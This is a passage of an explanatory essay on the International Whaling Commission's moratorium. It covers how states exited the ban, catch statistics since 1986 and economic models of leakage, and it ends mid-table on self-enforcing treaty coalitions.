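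These disputes have made little difference to the whalers. Iceland has set commercial quotas since 2006, the first year its promise allowed them, and its whalers were still hunting in the summer of 2026. The News International's *Iceland plans permanent Whaling ban, leaving only Norway and Japan* (2026) reports that the government announced in September 2026 that it would introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027. An earlier government had issued licences that run to 2029, according to Williams (2026), in *Iceland towards ban on whaling*. If parliament passes the bill, Iceland's own law will end its whaling, but its exemption from the moratorium will remain in place.

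### Leaving for good

When one government gives notice that it is leaving the convention, Article XI allows every other member a month from receiving a copy of the notice to do the same. The drafters seem to have expected that one state's departure might make others want to leave, just as one state's objection might make others want to object.

Canada left the commission after the vote for the moratorium, although it had stopped commercial whaling in 1972. Caron cites a press report that Canada feared the commission would extend its rules to smaller species that Canadians hunted, such as narwhals and belugas.

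Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 26 December 2018, six days before the 1 January deadline. At Florianópolis in Brazil that September, a majority of the commission had declared that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The Japanese government argued that the convention had two purposes, to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry, and that it had spent thirty years trying to persuade the commission to honour both. According to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, the government also complained that members had never properly carried out the review due by 1990.

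Leaving the commission freed Japan from the moratorium but also ended its right to issue permits under Article VIII. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic at the same time. In its own waters, its whalers could now openly hunt for profit without justifying each catch as a research sample. They began with minke, sei and Bryde's whales, and Japan later added fin whales. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says it calculates its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, the formula the commission's scientists developed for setting safe catches. The commission has accepted the formula but has never used it to set a commercial quota above zero.

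Japan can therefore claim to follow the commission's science while rejecting its decision. But other members have no vote on Japan's catch limits and cannot stop it from raising them later.

### Subsistence hunts that the members approve

Some hunters in countries that support the moratorium also kill whales, with the commission's permission. Paragraph 13 of the Schedule lets the commission set limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling separately from the commercial limits, so the moratorium does not apply to these hunts. According to the legal scholars Fitzmaurice and Rydberg, four members have them: Denmark for Greenland, Russia for Chukotka in its far east, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for the island of Bequia, and the United States for Alaska. The American allowance may also cover the Makah people of Washington State, who have sought to resume their hunt.

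The whalers may use the meat only for local consumption, and the Scientific Committee advises on how many whales each stock can spare. For 2019 to 2025, the limits allowed the native peoples of Alaska and Chukotka to land up to 392 bowhead whales between them. They could strike no more than 67 a year, apart from unused strikes carried over. Hunters in West Greenland could strike up to 164 minkes a year, and those on Bequia could take up to 28 humpbacks over the period.

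Subsistence whalers hunt within limits that members have adopted under the same three-quarters rule as the moratorium. Their hunts are therefore not defection in the sense of the ten-state example, in which a defector sets its own limit, or none, after the others have agreed to hold back.

That rule also gives the whaling states some leverage. At the 2002 meeting, members voted 32 to 11 to renew the bowhead limit, one vote short of the majority required. Nobody disputed that Alaskan and Chukotkan communities needed the meat, and the Scientific Committee had agreed that the stock could sustain the hunt. Some of the eleven said they voted no because the commission would not give a similar allowance to four coastal whaling towns in Japan. That October, at the special meeting that admitted Iceland, members approved the bowhead limit by consensus but again turned down the request for Japan's towns.

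In 2018 the commission adopted a procedure that automatically extends subsistence limits if the hunt stays the same and the scientists find no harm to the stock. Members first used it in 2024, extending the existing limits for six years from 2026, according to *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*, a statement from NOAA, the American government's ocean agency. The procedure gives hunters more security and makes it harder for other members to use the hunters' food supply as a bargaining chip.

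### Selling the meat abroad

The moratorium restricts catching whales but does not regulate trade in whale products. That falls under a separate treaty, the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which bans commercial trade in the species its members consider most threatened, including the large whales. A state can enter a reservation for a particular species, and the other members then treat it as a non-member when it trades in that species.

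Norway, Iceland and Japan all hold CITES reservations for whales that they hunt, so they can lawfully trade the meat with one another, but they cannot sell it commercially to CITES members that accept the trade ban. Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products over fifteen years under their country's reservation, according to an Animal Welfare Institute report on Norway. The whaling commission's 2001 resolution also asked Norway to reconsider its export permits, but it could not force Norway to stop the trade or the hunt.

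## How many whales have been killed since the ban, and what did the ban achieve?

Whalers from five countries have killed about 51,000 whales since the moratorium took effect. They hunted under objections, research permits or Iceland's reservation, except in Japan's latest hunts, which took place outside the convention. In the 1960s the world's whalers killed about 51,000 whales every nine months. The ban's share of the drop is harder to determine, because whaling had already shrunk a great deal before members voted for the ban in 1982.

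### Counting the catch

The commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place* totals 56,809 whales through the 2018/19 season. It includes whales that gunners shot and lost, but not those that died by accident in fishing nets.

That total overstates how many whales the defectors killed. Aboriginal subsistence hunters killed 11,069 of them, and another 199 come from unconfirmed reports, nearly all about Indonesia, which is not a member. Members also reported 145 illegal kills, 144 of them by South Koreans. The remaining 45,396 whales died in hunts that relied on one of the exits from the moratorium.

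For the years since 2018, the Norwegian figures up to 2025 come from the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research's quota advice, *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026* (Biuw and Øien, 2026). The Japanese figures, and the Icelandic ones up to 2023, come from *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency and four other campaign groups.

| State | Exit used | Whales killed, 1985/86 to 2018/19 | Whales killed since |
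|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Special permits | 17,559 | 79 |
| Japan | Objection | 5,519 | – |
| Japan | Withdrawal | – | 1,430 (to 2023) |
| Norway | Objection | 14,037 | 3,859 (to 2026) |
| Norway | Special permits | 289 | – |
| Soviet Union | Objection | 6,056 | – |
| Iceland | Reservation | 1,305 | 266 (to 2026) |
| Iceland | Special permits | 562 | – |
| South Korea | Special permits | 69 | – |
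| All five | | 45,396 | 5,634 |

The campaign groups count more than 44,000 whales killed by August 2024. Their figure covers only Japan, Norway and Iceland, including whales killed under research permits and Japan's catch since it left the convention. It leaves out subsistence hunts, the Soviet Union's 6,056 whales and South Korea's 69. Adding the Soviet and South Korean whales and the later Norwegian and Icelandic catches brings their figure to about 51,000 as well.

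Little of this whaling broke the rules. The 145 illegal kills and the 3,912 whales that Japan killed under JARPA II, the Antarctic programme that the International Court of Justice ruled against in 2014, make up about 9% of the whales killed up to 2018/19 outside the subsistence hunts. No court has found the rest unlawful. The commission still lists the JARPA II whales under special permits, with a note about the case. Its list depends on what governments report, and such reports can be very wrong, as the Soviet Union's second logbook showed.

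By the end of 1987, members had killed nearly half of the whales they would kill under objection up to 2018. In each of the first two Antarctic seasons of the ban, Soviet whalers killed 3,028 minkes and Japanese whalers killed 1,941. By 1991 Japan's research fleet was almost the only one still hunting, apart from subsistence whalers, and it killed 288 whales that season. The annual catch then rose as Norway resumed commercial whaling and Japan enlarged its research hunts, reaching 1,921 in 2005. In 2023 the three remaining whaling states killed 825 whales.

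### Norway's unfilled quota

Norwegian whalers kill far fewer whales than the law allows. In 2026 the government allowed them to kill 1,641 minke whales and they killed 418, according to fisheries authority figures reported in the Times of Suriname article *Noorwegen doodt weer honderden walvissen*.

| Year | Quota | Catch | Share of quota caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 232 | 218 | 94% |
| 1998 | 671 | 625 | 93% |
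| 2005 | 796 | 639 | 80% |
| 2006 | 1,052 | 544 | 52% |
| 2014 | 1,286 | 736 | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,157 | 415 | 36% |
| 2025 | 1,406 | 429 | 31% |
| 2026 | 1,641 | 418 | 25% |

The quota probably did limit the catch in the 1990s, since whalers came close to filling it. In 2006 the government raised the quota by about a third, and the catch fell by 15%. Whalers have never since caught much more than two-thirds of the quota, so something else must be limiting the catch.

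Norway's whaling quota is rising because its whalers don't fill it. The base quota for 2022 to 2027 is 917 whales a year, of which 664 are for the northeastern Atlantic and 253 for the waters around Jan Mayen, an island further west. The government adds any whales left uncaught in the northeastern Atlantic to the next year's quota. Whalers left 724 uncaught there between 2022 and 2025, which raised the 2026 quota to 1,641.

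The commission's scientists tested carrying over unused quota on small areas, one at a time, but Norway pools it across the whole northeastern Atlantic. Biuw and Øien are uncertain whether this pooling is compatible with sustainable management, though they still advised the government to continue it in 2026 and reconsider before 2028. A Norwegian advisory committee on marine mammals did not support the quota of 1,641. According to the Institute of Marine Research, the committee preferred to carry over only the unused quota from 2025, for a total of 1,152.

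Norway also uses a less cautious setting of the commission's formula, the Revised Management Procedure. The formula aims to leave a stock, after a hundred years, at a chosen percentage of the size it would have without hunting. The commission chose 72%. According to *Frozen in Time* (Altherr, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016), Norway began lowering its target in 2001, when an unusually high share of females in earlier catches would otherwise have forced a cut in the quota. It lowered the target in steps to 60%, which allows a larger catch.

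For now these choices make little difference to the whales, because whalers leave most of the extra quota unused. The latest estimate for the northeastern Atlantic is about 105,000 minkes, compared with about 80,000 in the late 1990s, and Biuw and Øien describe the stock as stable. The 2026 catch was about 0.4% of the stock. If demand recovered, whalers could lawfully kill almost four times as many whales in one season as they did in 2026.

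There is little sign that demand will recover. In a 2022 poll that the campaign groups cite, 2% of Norwegians said they often ate whale meat, down from 4% in 2019. In 2014, the best year for whalers since the ban, Norwegian fur farmers fed their animals 113,700 kilograms of whale meat, equal to nearly an eighth of the meat landed that year. The fleet shrank from 34 boats in 1998 to 10 in 2025, a figure from ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*.

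The Norwegian government has tried to keep the industry going by exempting whaling boats from fuel tax, helping to pay for freezers, advertising the meat and covering the cost of a DNA register of the whales killed. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the subsidies came to at least half the value of the meat landed in some years. The agency campaigns against whaling and has an interest in making the industry look hopeless, but Norway's own figures also show the decline in boats and catches.

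### Iceland and Japan

Iceland's hunt stops and starts with the Japanese market, where its whalers sell most of their fin whale meat. They killed no fin whales in eleven of the twenty-one seasons from 2006 to 2026, although their exemption from the moratorium applied throughout. Their largest catch was 155, in 2015.

Iceland's recent seasons have also been irregular for domestic reasons. In 2022 observers filmed how badly some whales died, and the fisheries minister delayed the 2023 season by more than two months. Whalers killed 24 fin whales in 2023. They had a permit for 128 in 2024 but did not hunt. In 2025 Kristján Loftsson, who runs the whaling company Hvalur, said that prices in Japan were too low to justify hunting, according to Mongabay's *Iceland plans to resume whale hunting this summer* (2026).

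Hvalur's two boats went back to sea in June 2026. They killed 93 fin whales and lost about 25 days of the 94-day season to bad weather, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland's Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). The quota was 150. Gronholt-Pedersen's *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (2026) reports that Loftsson expects the government's planned bill for a permanent ban to fail, because parliament has discussed similar bills without passing one.

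Japan killed fewer whales after it left the convention than before. In 2018, while it was still a member, it issued permits under which whalers killed 306 whales in the North Pacific and 334 in the Antarctic. From 2019 to 2023, its commercial whalers killed between 256 and 307 a year. The North Pacific catch hardly changed, and the Antarctic hunt ended. This suggests that Japan's aim in leaving was not simply to kill as many whales as possible.

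In June 2024 Japan added fin whales to its hunt, with a quota of 59 a year. Fin whaling began that August with a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, which cost 7.5 billion yen, or about $47 million. The whaling company Kyodo Senpaku paid for the ship with government loans, and the city of Shimonoseki contributed 300 million yen. The loans were a subsidy only to the extent that their terms were better than a bank would have offered. A bank might well have refused to finance more whaling, because Japan already had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold whale meat in freezers before the 2024 season, nearly half of it imported from Iceland.

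In *Almost Saving Whales*, the political scientist Ian Hurd argues that governments subsidise whaling in every country that still hunts on any scale, and he calls it "essentially a nationalized industry". He presumes that the subsidies continue because governments think some voters care about whaling. This doesn't fit well with the ten-state example, in which a defector gains from its catch. If a hunt loses money, the government would save money by stopping it, so stopping must have some other drawback, perhaps anger in fishing towns or the embarrassment of giving way to foreign pressure.

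### Whaling was shrinking anyway

Campaign groups estimate that whalers killed more than 700,000 whales in the 1960s, or about 70,000 a year. In 1986 Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union together killed about 6,200, less than a tenth of that yearly average. All three had objected to the moratorium, so it did not yet bind them and can't explain why they were killing so few.

States bound by the ban, such as Brazil, had also been whaling, so the world's catch just before the ban was somewhat larger than 6,200. Even so, most of the decline in catches since the 1960s happened before the moratorium. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada had already stopped whaling, and Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978.

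They left mainly because whaling no longer paid. The fleets had used up the largest whales and needed more boats to find what was left. The makers of margarine and soap, once the main buyers of whale oil, could use vegetable and fish oils instead.

Norway's experience fits this account. Its whalers killed about 20,000 whales a year in the late 1940s and the 1950s, but only about 2,000 a year in the decade before the ban. Nearly all of the later catch was minkes killed for meat, which small boats could hunt from the coast. Norway's catch fell by nine-tenths while its government was still free to set almost any policy it liked.

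The commission's cuts and species bans also deserve some credit for the earlier decline, and in 1979 it banned factory ships from hunting anything except minkes. But those measures came after the industry had begun to collapse, so it is hard to tell how much they achieved.

### What the ban changed

Hurd still regards the regulation of whaling as "a tremendous success". He says it brought almost all whale species out of danger, and that campaigners made whaling unacceptable in most of the world. He concedes that the commission can neither enforce its ban nor abandon it, and that the whaling states have moved outside its control.

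The best evidence for the moratorium's own effect comes from the states that wanted to continue whaling. South Korea, which had lost its chance to object, let its whalers kill 69 minkes under permits in 1986 and issued no permits after that. Norway's catch dropped from about 2,000 a year before the ban to fewer than 380 in each of 1986 and 1987. It then suspended commercial whaling under threat of American sanctions and killed only 289 whales for research between 1988 and 1994.

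Japan's Antarctic catch fell even more sharply, from 1,941 minkes in its last season under its objection to the moratorium to 273 in its first under permits. The drop came from both the moratorium and the American pressure that made Japan accept it, since the United States could not have demanded compliance without a rule.

In 1985/86 and 1986/87, Japan and the Soviet Union together killed 4,969 minkes a season in the Antarctic. At that rate, they would have killed very roughly 159,000 in the thirty-two seasons from 1987/88 to 2018/19. Japan actually killed about 12,000, and the Soviet Union and Russia killed none. The difference, some 147,000 whales, is nearly three times the number that all the defectors have killed since the ban.

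That figure probably overstates what the ban prevented. It assumes that people would have kept buying whale meat at the 1986 rate and that the Soviet fleet would have kept whaling through the Soviet Union's collapse. The Soviet Union also stopped whaling while its objection to the moratorium was still valid, so it had no legal obligation to stop. Norway's unfilled quotas since 2006 suggest that the market would have shrunk even without the ban.

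The ban may be partly responsible for the weak market, though. The trade rules that followed the moratorium closed almost every foreign market except Japan to Norwegian and Icelandic whalers. Very little whale meat was on sale in Norway for several years, and the industry may have permanently lost customers as a result. Where campaigners persuaded people that whaling was cruel or backward, they reduced demand as well as supply. Anyone who argues that economics rather than the ban ended whaling therefore has to explain why demand fell, and the ban is one possible cause.

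It seems most likely that economics and depletion ended whaling on the scale of the 1960s, and that the moratorium ended much of what remained. Most of the whales it saved were probably minkes, which made up four-fifths of the catches the commission has listed since the ban. The ban did much less for the giant species, because the commission had already closed most of those hunts by 1982.

### Which whales came back

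Eastern Australia's humpbacks have made the most striking recovery. There were perhaps only 150 of them in the 1960s, after the illegal Soviet hunts, and about 50,000 migrated past Australia in 2026, according to The Queenslander's *'Not all good news' amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). That works out to growth of nearly 10% a year for sixty years.

Southern humpbacks would have been increasing when the moratorium took effect whether or not the members had voted for it. The commission had closed the hunt for them in 1963, and the Soviet fleets stopped taking them illegally well before the 1982 vote. News reports still often credit the moratorium with recoveries like this one.

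The ban may matter more to humpbacks now that they have recovered. Before 1982 the commission set catch limits stock by stock, and a stock of 50,000 humpbacks would have been an obvious candidate for a new limit above zero. Under the moratorium the limit stays at zero however many whales there are, which is what the whaling states complain about. The ban therefore protects recovered stocks, which could support a hunt, more than scarce ones, which few members would agree to open to whaling.

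Fin whales have recovered unevenly. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes them as "vulnerable" worldwide but of "least concern" in the North Atlantic, Gronholt-Pedersen writes. Iceland hunts them in the North Atlantic. Japan's new hunt is in the North Pacific, where the campaign groups say scientists have not agreed on how many fin whales there are.

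Other whales have hardly recovered. Antarctic blue whales have been increasing but are still a small fraction of their number before whaling. The North Atlantic right whale gained legal protection in the 1930s, half a century before the moratorium, and only a few hundred survive. Ships hit them and fishing gear entangles them, and the moratorium does not restrict shipping or fishing.

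## How much of the others' restraint does a defector undo?

A defector can do more damage than in the ten-state example, where the group loses only the whales that the defector itself fails to spare. It may catch whales that the members have spared, since a growing stock is easier to hunt. It may also hunt more because the members' restraint has made whale meat scarcer and more expensive. Other members may leave the treaty in response.

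Economists call it leakage when outsiders take more because members take less. The leakage rate is the outsiders' extra take divided by the members' cut. Suppose ten states each catch 100 whales a year, nine of them stop, and the tenth raises its catch to 280. The nine have cut 900 whales and the tenth has added 180, so the leakage rate is 20%. At 100%, the nine would have saved no whales, and each would be 3.5 units worse off for its restraint.

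### Hunting the whales that others spare

The growth formula from the single-owner example, *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), can show how large leakage might be. If *K*, the unhunted stock, is still 100,000 whales but *r*, the fastest growth rate, is 4% instead of 5%, the largest sustainable catch is 1,000 a year, from a stock of 50,000.

Suppose a whale sells for $10,000 and a boat costs $3,000 a day to run. In an unhunted sea a boat catches one whale a day, and its catch falls in proportion to the stock. With 30,000 whales left, a boat catches 0.3 a day, which just covers its costs. Under open access, where anyone may send out a boat, owners add boats when the stock is above 30,000 and withdraw them when it is below. The stock therefore settles at 30,000, and whalers catch the 840 whales by which it grows each year.

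If ten states share that catch equally, each takes 84 whales. If nine of them then stop, the stock grows for some years. The tenth state's boats then catch more than 0.3 whales a day and make a profit, so their owners send more boats until the stock is back at 30,000. The tenth state ends up catching all 840 whales. Its catch has risen by 756, exactly what the other nine gave up, so the leakage rate is 100%. The stock would still have ended at 30,000 if ninety-nine states out of a hundred had stopped.

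This depends on the tenth state letting its whalers do as they like. Other policies and prices give very different results.

| The outsider's hunt | Stock in the long run | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 30,000 | 840 |
| Open access, with a subsidy for a third of the boats' costs | 20,000 | 640 |
| Open access, after the price of a whale halves | 60,000 | 960 |
| A cap of 500 whales a year | about 85,000 | 500 |
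| 1,200 whales a year, whatever the cost | 0 | 0 |

If the outsider's catch is capped at 500 whales a year, a stock of 30,000 grows by 340 a year at first. It keeps growing until its natural increase slows to 500 a year, at about 85,000 whales. The outsider's catch has risen from 84 to 500, a leakage rate of 55%, yet the stock has nearly tripled. The leakage rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the whales.

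The cap of 500 whales a year works only if the stock is large enough to begin with. Below about 14,600 whales, the stock grows by fewer than 500 a year, so catching the full 500 would eventually wipe it out. A steady catch of 1,200 a year is more than the stock can ever replace. It would wipe out a stock of 30,000 in less than fifty years, but someone would have to subsidize the crews, who would lose money on every whale.

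Five outsiders with caps of 100 whales each do the same damage as one with a cap of 500, while a single outsider with no cap can undo all of the others' restraint. The number of defectors therefore matters less than how many boats they can send, how much whale meat they can sell and what limits they set for themselves.

Even a government that cares about the resource may take more when others take less. *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, models this for emissions. In the model, countries outside the treaty choose their emissions after seeing what its members do. Each extra tonne does more harm when the total is already high, so when the members cut, an outsider's own emissions harm it less and it has less reason to hold back. Something similar could happen with whales if a government worries about its catch only while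 the species looks scarce.

### Norway's minke whales

*On the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* (Conrad and Bjørndal, 1993) uses a more realistic model for the minke whales of the northeastern Atlantic, the stock that Norway mainly hunts. The model assumes that whales take seven years to mature and that a tenth of the adults die naturally each year. Using Norway's recorded catches since 1938, the paper estimates that the stock had 82,093 adults before the hunt, just under 52,000 in 1973 and 58,742 in 1990.

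They then calculated the yearly catch that would earn the most in the long run if the government used quotas to keep the fleet small. The answer depended heavily on the price of a whale. These results assume a fleet of average efficiency, a 4% interest rate and costs of about 714,000 kroner per boat per season.

| Price per whale (kroner) | Most profitable yearly catch | Boats | Adult whales in the sea | Yearly profit |
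|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,714 | 145 | 7 | 80,995 | $9,075 |
| 50,000 | 1,297 | 77 | 68,142 | $1.5 million |
| 64,285 | 1,627 | 110 | 59,977 | $4.0 million |

A price drop of less than a third eliminates almost all the profit and nearly nine-tenths of the catch. With a less efficient fleet, whaling at the lowest price is unprofitable, and the stock returns to its unhunted size. More than 51,000 adults remained under every combination of prices, interest rates and efficiency that Conrad and Bjørndal tried.

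Their calculation assumes that a government limits the number of boats. Amundsen, Bjørndal and Conrad (1995), in *Open access harvesting of the Northeast Atlantic minke whale*, dropped that assumption and found that even open access was unlikely to have driven this stock to extinction.

Norway's hunt is now far smaller than either model allows for. Under the 1993 equations, a steady catch of 418 adults a year, the number of whales Norwegians killed in 2026, would leave about 78,700 adults, or 96% of the unhunted stock. The stock could replace at most about 1,736 a year, so it could probably withstand even the full 2026 quota of 1,641. These figures are rough because the model's growth estimates are more than thirty years old and whalers also kill young whales.

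Conrad and Bjørndal left out the value that people place on living whales, which they thought important but hard to measure. *Dynamic and static approaches to mixed good management* (1998) included it for the same stock and concluded, contrary to them, that there were too few minkes in the northeastern Atlantic and that a measure as drastic as the moratorium made sense. A hunt that doesn't threaten a stock's survival can still do great harm to people who mind each death.

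Norway has also had little restraint by other states to undo here. Conrad and Bjørndal could reconstruct the stock's history from Norwegian catches alone, so when Norway defects, the treaty mostly loses Norway's own restraint.

### One stock or many

The whaling commission recognises four stocks of minke whales in the North Atlantic: off eastern Canada, off West Greenland, in the central North Atlantic and in the northeast. According to *Rule of Law and Transparency in Modern Norwegian Whaling (2006-2015)*, Norway has at some time hunted all of them except the Canadian one. If whales rarely move between stocks, heavy hunting of one has little effect on the others.

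Suppose the 100,000 whales in the example were instead divided into ten separate stocks of 10,000, with one state hunting each. If nine states stop hunting and the tenth allows open access, the tenth state's stock settles at 3,000 and the other nine stocks recover fully, leaving 93,000 whales. When the ten states shared a single stock, the same defector left 30,000.

Southern bluefin tuna are close to the worst case. They are a single stock that spawns south of Java and spreads through the Pacific, Indian and Atlantic oceans, according to *Development of Southern Bluefin Tuna Fisheries*, a history from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Boats from any country can catch them on the high seas, outside every state's 200-mile zone.

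### The tuna that members left in the water

Japan and Australia caught most of the southern bluefin in the early decades, and the world's catch peaked at about 81,600 tonnes in 1961. By the mid-1980s the stock was in trouble. Australia, Japan and New Zealand began applying strict quotas to their fleets in 1985, and in 1994 they set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). This arrangement did not cover boats from South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia. The catches below come from CCSBT's *Review of SBT Fisheries* (2003).

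| Year | Australia, Japan and New Zealand (tonnes) | Everyone else (tonnes) | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 33,079 | 246 | 1% |
| 1990 | 12,171 | 1,698 | 12% |
| 1995 | 10,811 | 2,868 | 21% |
| 1999 | 13,567 | 6,237 | 31% |

Between 1985 and 1990 the three states cut their catch by about 20,900 tonnes and the others added about 1,450, a leakage rate of 7%. Measured from 1985 to 1999, the rate is 31%. Leakage took years to build up, as in the whale example, where owners must see a profit before they send boats. According to anecdotal reports, Taiwanese vessels moved onto grounds that Japanese vessels had left after filling their quota.

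The 31% could be too high, because Japanese buyers paid very well for this fish and some of the newcomers would probably have come anyway. It could also be too low, because the three states did not give up all of the 19,500 tonnes by choice. AdelaideAZ's *Port Lincoln southern bluefin tuna fishing seriously cut back by catch quotas*, a local history of the Australian fleet, reports that fishermen could not catch even their reduced quotas between 1983 and 1988. If the members gave up less by choice, the newcomers undid a larger share of it. The catch figures are also doubtful, since CCSBT's *Secretariat Review of Catches* (2020) warns that fleets may have substantially under-reported for ten to twenty years before 2006.

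The newcomers were not breaking the law. When boats from a state outside a treaty ignore its limits on the high seas, their fishing counts as unregulated, not illegal, according to FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*. In a coastal state's own zone, the same boats would be poaching, and the state could force them out.

Boat owners can also avoid a treaty by registering their boats in a state that has not joined it. Canada told a meeting of NAFO, the organisation that regulates fishing in the northwest Atlantic, that 12 boats from non-member states had fished there in 1995, seven registered in Belize, two in Honduras, two in Sierra Leone and one in Panama. They caught an estimated 10,950 tonnes, mostly redfish. There had been up to 47 such boats in 1989. An owner needs only one state willing to register the boat, and that state need not have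 a fishing industry of its own.

In the tuna fishery, leakage shrank after the main outsiders joined the commission: South Korea in 2001, Taiwan in 2002 and Indonesia in 2008. By 2019 the commission was setting aside only 306 tonnes of a 17,647-tonne limit for illegal or unregulated catches by non-members. The stock remains badly depleted, at an estimated 23% of its unfished level in 2023, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna*.

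### When restraint raises the price

Members' restraint can help an outsider even if they never hunt the same animals, as long as they sell to the same buyers. Suppose each $1,000 rise in the price of a whale makes buyers want 60 fewer whales and leads outsiders to catch 40 more. If members cut their catch by 100, the price rises by $1,000 and outsiders replace 40 of the missing whales, a leakage rate of 40%. The rate would be zero if outsiders couldn't catch more, and 100% if buyers bought the same number at any price.

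Scarcity can raise prices sharply, as it did for Norwegian whale meat. Norwegian whalers killed 1,869 minkes in 1983 and 804 in 1984, and the average value of a whale rose from about 24,400 kroner to 40,600, according to Conrad and Bjørndal's figures. In 1987 the whalers killed 375, worth about 56,800 kroner each. General inflation explains some of the rise, but not a two-thirds increase in one year.

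For whales, though, this kind of leakage is probably small today. The CITES trade ban keeps buyers in most countries from turning to Norwegian or Icelandic meat. Norwegian whalers also leave most of their quota uncaught, so the price is evidently not high enough to make them hunt more.

Swordfish are a better test, because boats from many countries sell them in the same markets. In 2001 the United States closed Hawaii's longline swordfish fishery to protect the sea turtles caught on its hooks, and did not reopen it until April 2004. In *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, Chan and Pan found that American boats caught about 2,800 tonnes a year less in the North and Central Pacific during the closure than before, while foreign boats caught about 5,500 tonnes more.

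The foreign catch had already been growing by about 617 tonnes a year before the closure. Chan and Pan extended that trend past 2000 and compared foreign fleets' deviations from it with the American catch. For every tonne that American boats did not catch, foreign boats caught 1.01 tonnes more than expected from the trend. That would be complete leakage, and it would mean more turtles caught overall, because most foreign fleets caught more turtles for the same amount of fishing.

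In *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, Scorse, Richards and King (2017) reply that this is only a correlation. They point out that Spain and the European Union gave the Spanish fleet about $2.4 billion in subsidies between 2000 and 2006, and that Europeans were eating more fish after the outbreak of mad cow disease. Spain's catch in the eastern Pacific also averaged 8,204 tonnes a year in the nine years after the closure, compared with 4,802 during it. If the closure had caused the increase, the catch should have fallen when Hawaii's boats came back. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, funded an earlier version of the paper.

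The Spanish boats fished in the southeastern Pacific, outside the area that Chan and Pan studied, so this argument mainly weakens earlier research that looked further south. Scorse and colleagues find that only Taiwan and the Philippines raised their catches inside the area. They attribute most of Taiwan's increase to swordfish that its growing tuna fleet caught by accident, and they doubt that Filipino fishermen with hand lines were competing with Hawaii. They also argue that swordfish seldom move between regions of the Pacific. That makes it unlikely that Spain caught the fish Hawaii had left, but it does not rule out leakage through prices, which can happen whenever fleets sell in the same market.

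One-for-one replacement still looks too high. It would require buyers not to cut back at all, but American swordfish consumption was 22% lower during the closure than in the four years before it, and fresh imports stayed about level. Part of that fall had other causes, including an official warning about mercury. Chan and Pan's estimate also rests on only twenty-two yearly figures, and for much of that time American catches were falling while foreign catches were rising. The closure probably caused some leakage, but this evidence is not enough to determine the rate.

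### When other members leave too

A defector does the most damage if others follow it. In the ten-state example, if one defection prompts six more, the three states that still hold back are worse off than they would be with no treaty, so they are likely to defect too.

The FAO study describes how this happens in fisheries. Each government compares what it expects from cooperating with what it could get by fishing for itself. If it foresees that outsiders will take much of the benefit, it may never sign. If outsiders arrive unexpectedly, members have to repeat the comparison, and the treaty may collapse. The study cites research that found unexpected outsiders were a major reason the southern bluefin commission nearly broke down in the late 1990s.

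The moratorium has not unravelled in this way, even though Norway has hunted commercially since 1993. Most states that support the ban have no whaling fleet, so they would gain nothing by leaving.

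## How many states will stay in a treaty that nobody can enforce?

A state with whalers can gain by leaving. How much it gains depends on the remaining members, who may catch more whales once it has left. Since no court or police force can keep states in a treaty, the treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Most work on how large an unenforceable treaty can be starts from two papers. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* that stable groups exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating states. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

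### Join first, choose restraint later

The standard model is a two-stage game. First, each state decides independently whether to join. The members then choose the level of restraint that gives them the highest combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Most versions assume identical states, so economists can work out how many will join but not which ones.

A coalition, the group of states that join, is stable if it passes two tests. It is internally stable if no member would be better off outside a coalition with one member fewer. It is externally stable if no outsider would be better off inside a coalition with one member more. If *M*(*k*) is what each member gets when there are *k* members, and *O*(*k*) is what each outsider gets, the two conditions are:

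*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) and *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1)

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised these tests in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels. A firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output, much as a state outside a whaling treaty benefits from the whales that members spare.

### Why four states stay

In the ten-state example, a state that holds back loses 3.5 units, and each of the ten states, itself included, gains 1 unit. A coalition of *k* states therefore gains *k* units in total from each member's restraint. Its members all hold back if there are at least four of them, and otherwise none do.

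In a treaty with four members, each member gets 0.5 units. If one leaves, the other three stop holding back and everyone gets 0, so the state that left loses 0.5. With five members, each gets 1.5, but a state that leaves gets 4, because the remaining four still find restraint worthwhile. A state outside a four-member treaty gets 4 and would get only 1.5 by joining. Four is therefore the only size at which an active treaty is stable, and at that size the ten states together get 26 of a possible 65 units.

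Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, give the general rule. If one state's restraint costs it *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*, however many states there are. If a hundred states shared the whales, four would still refrain from whaling, and the hundred would together get 386 of a possible 9,650 units.

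A treaty on which nobody acts can also be stable. If two or fewer states have joined, one more signature won't bring the total to four, so no state has a reason to sign. The four states therefore need a way to get started together.

The table shows what happens to the same ten states if restraint costs more or less than 3.5.

| Cost of restraint to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Joint payoff | Joint payoff if all ten hold back | Share secured |
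|---|---|---|---|---|
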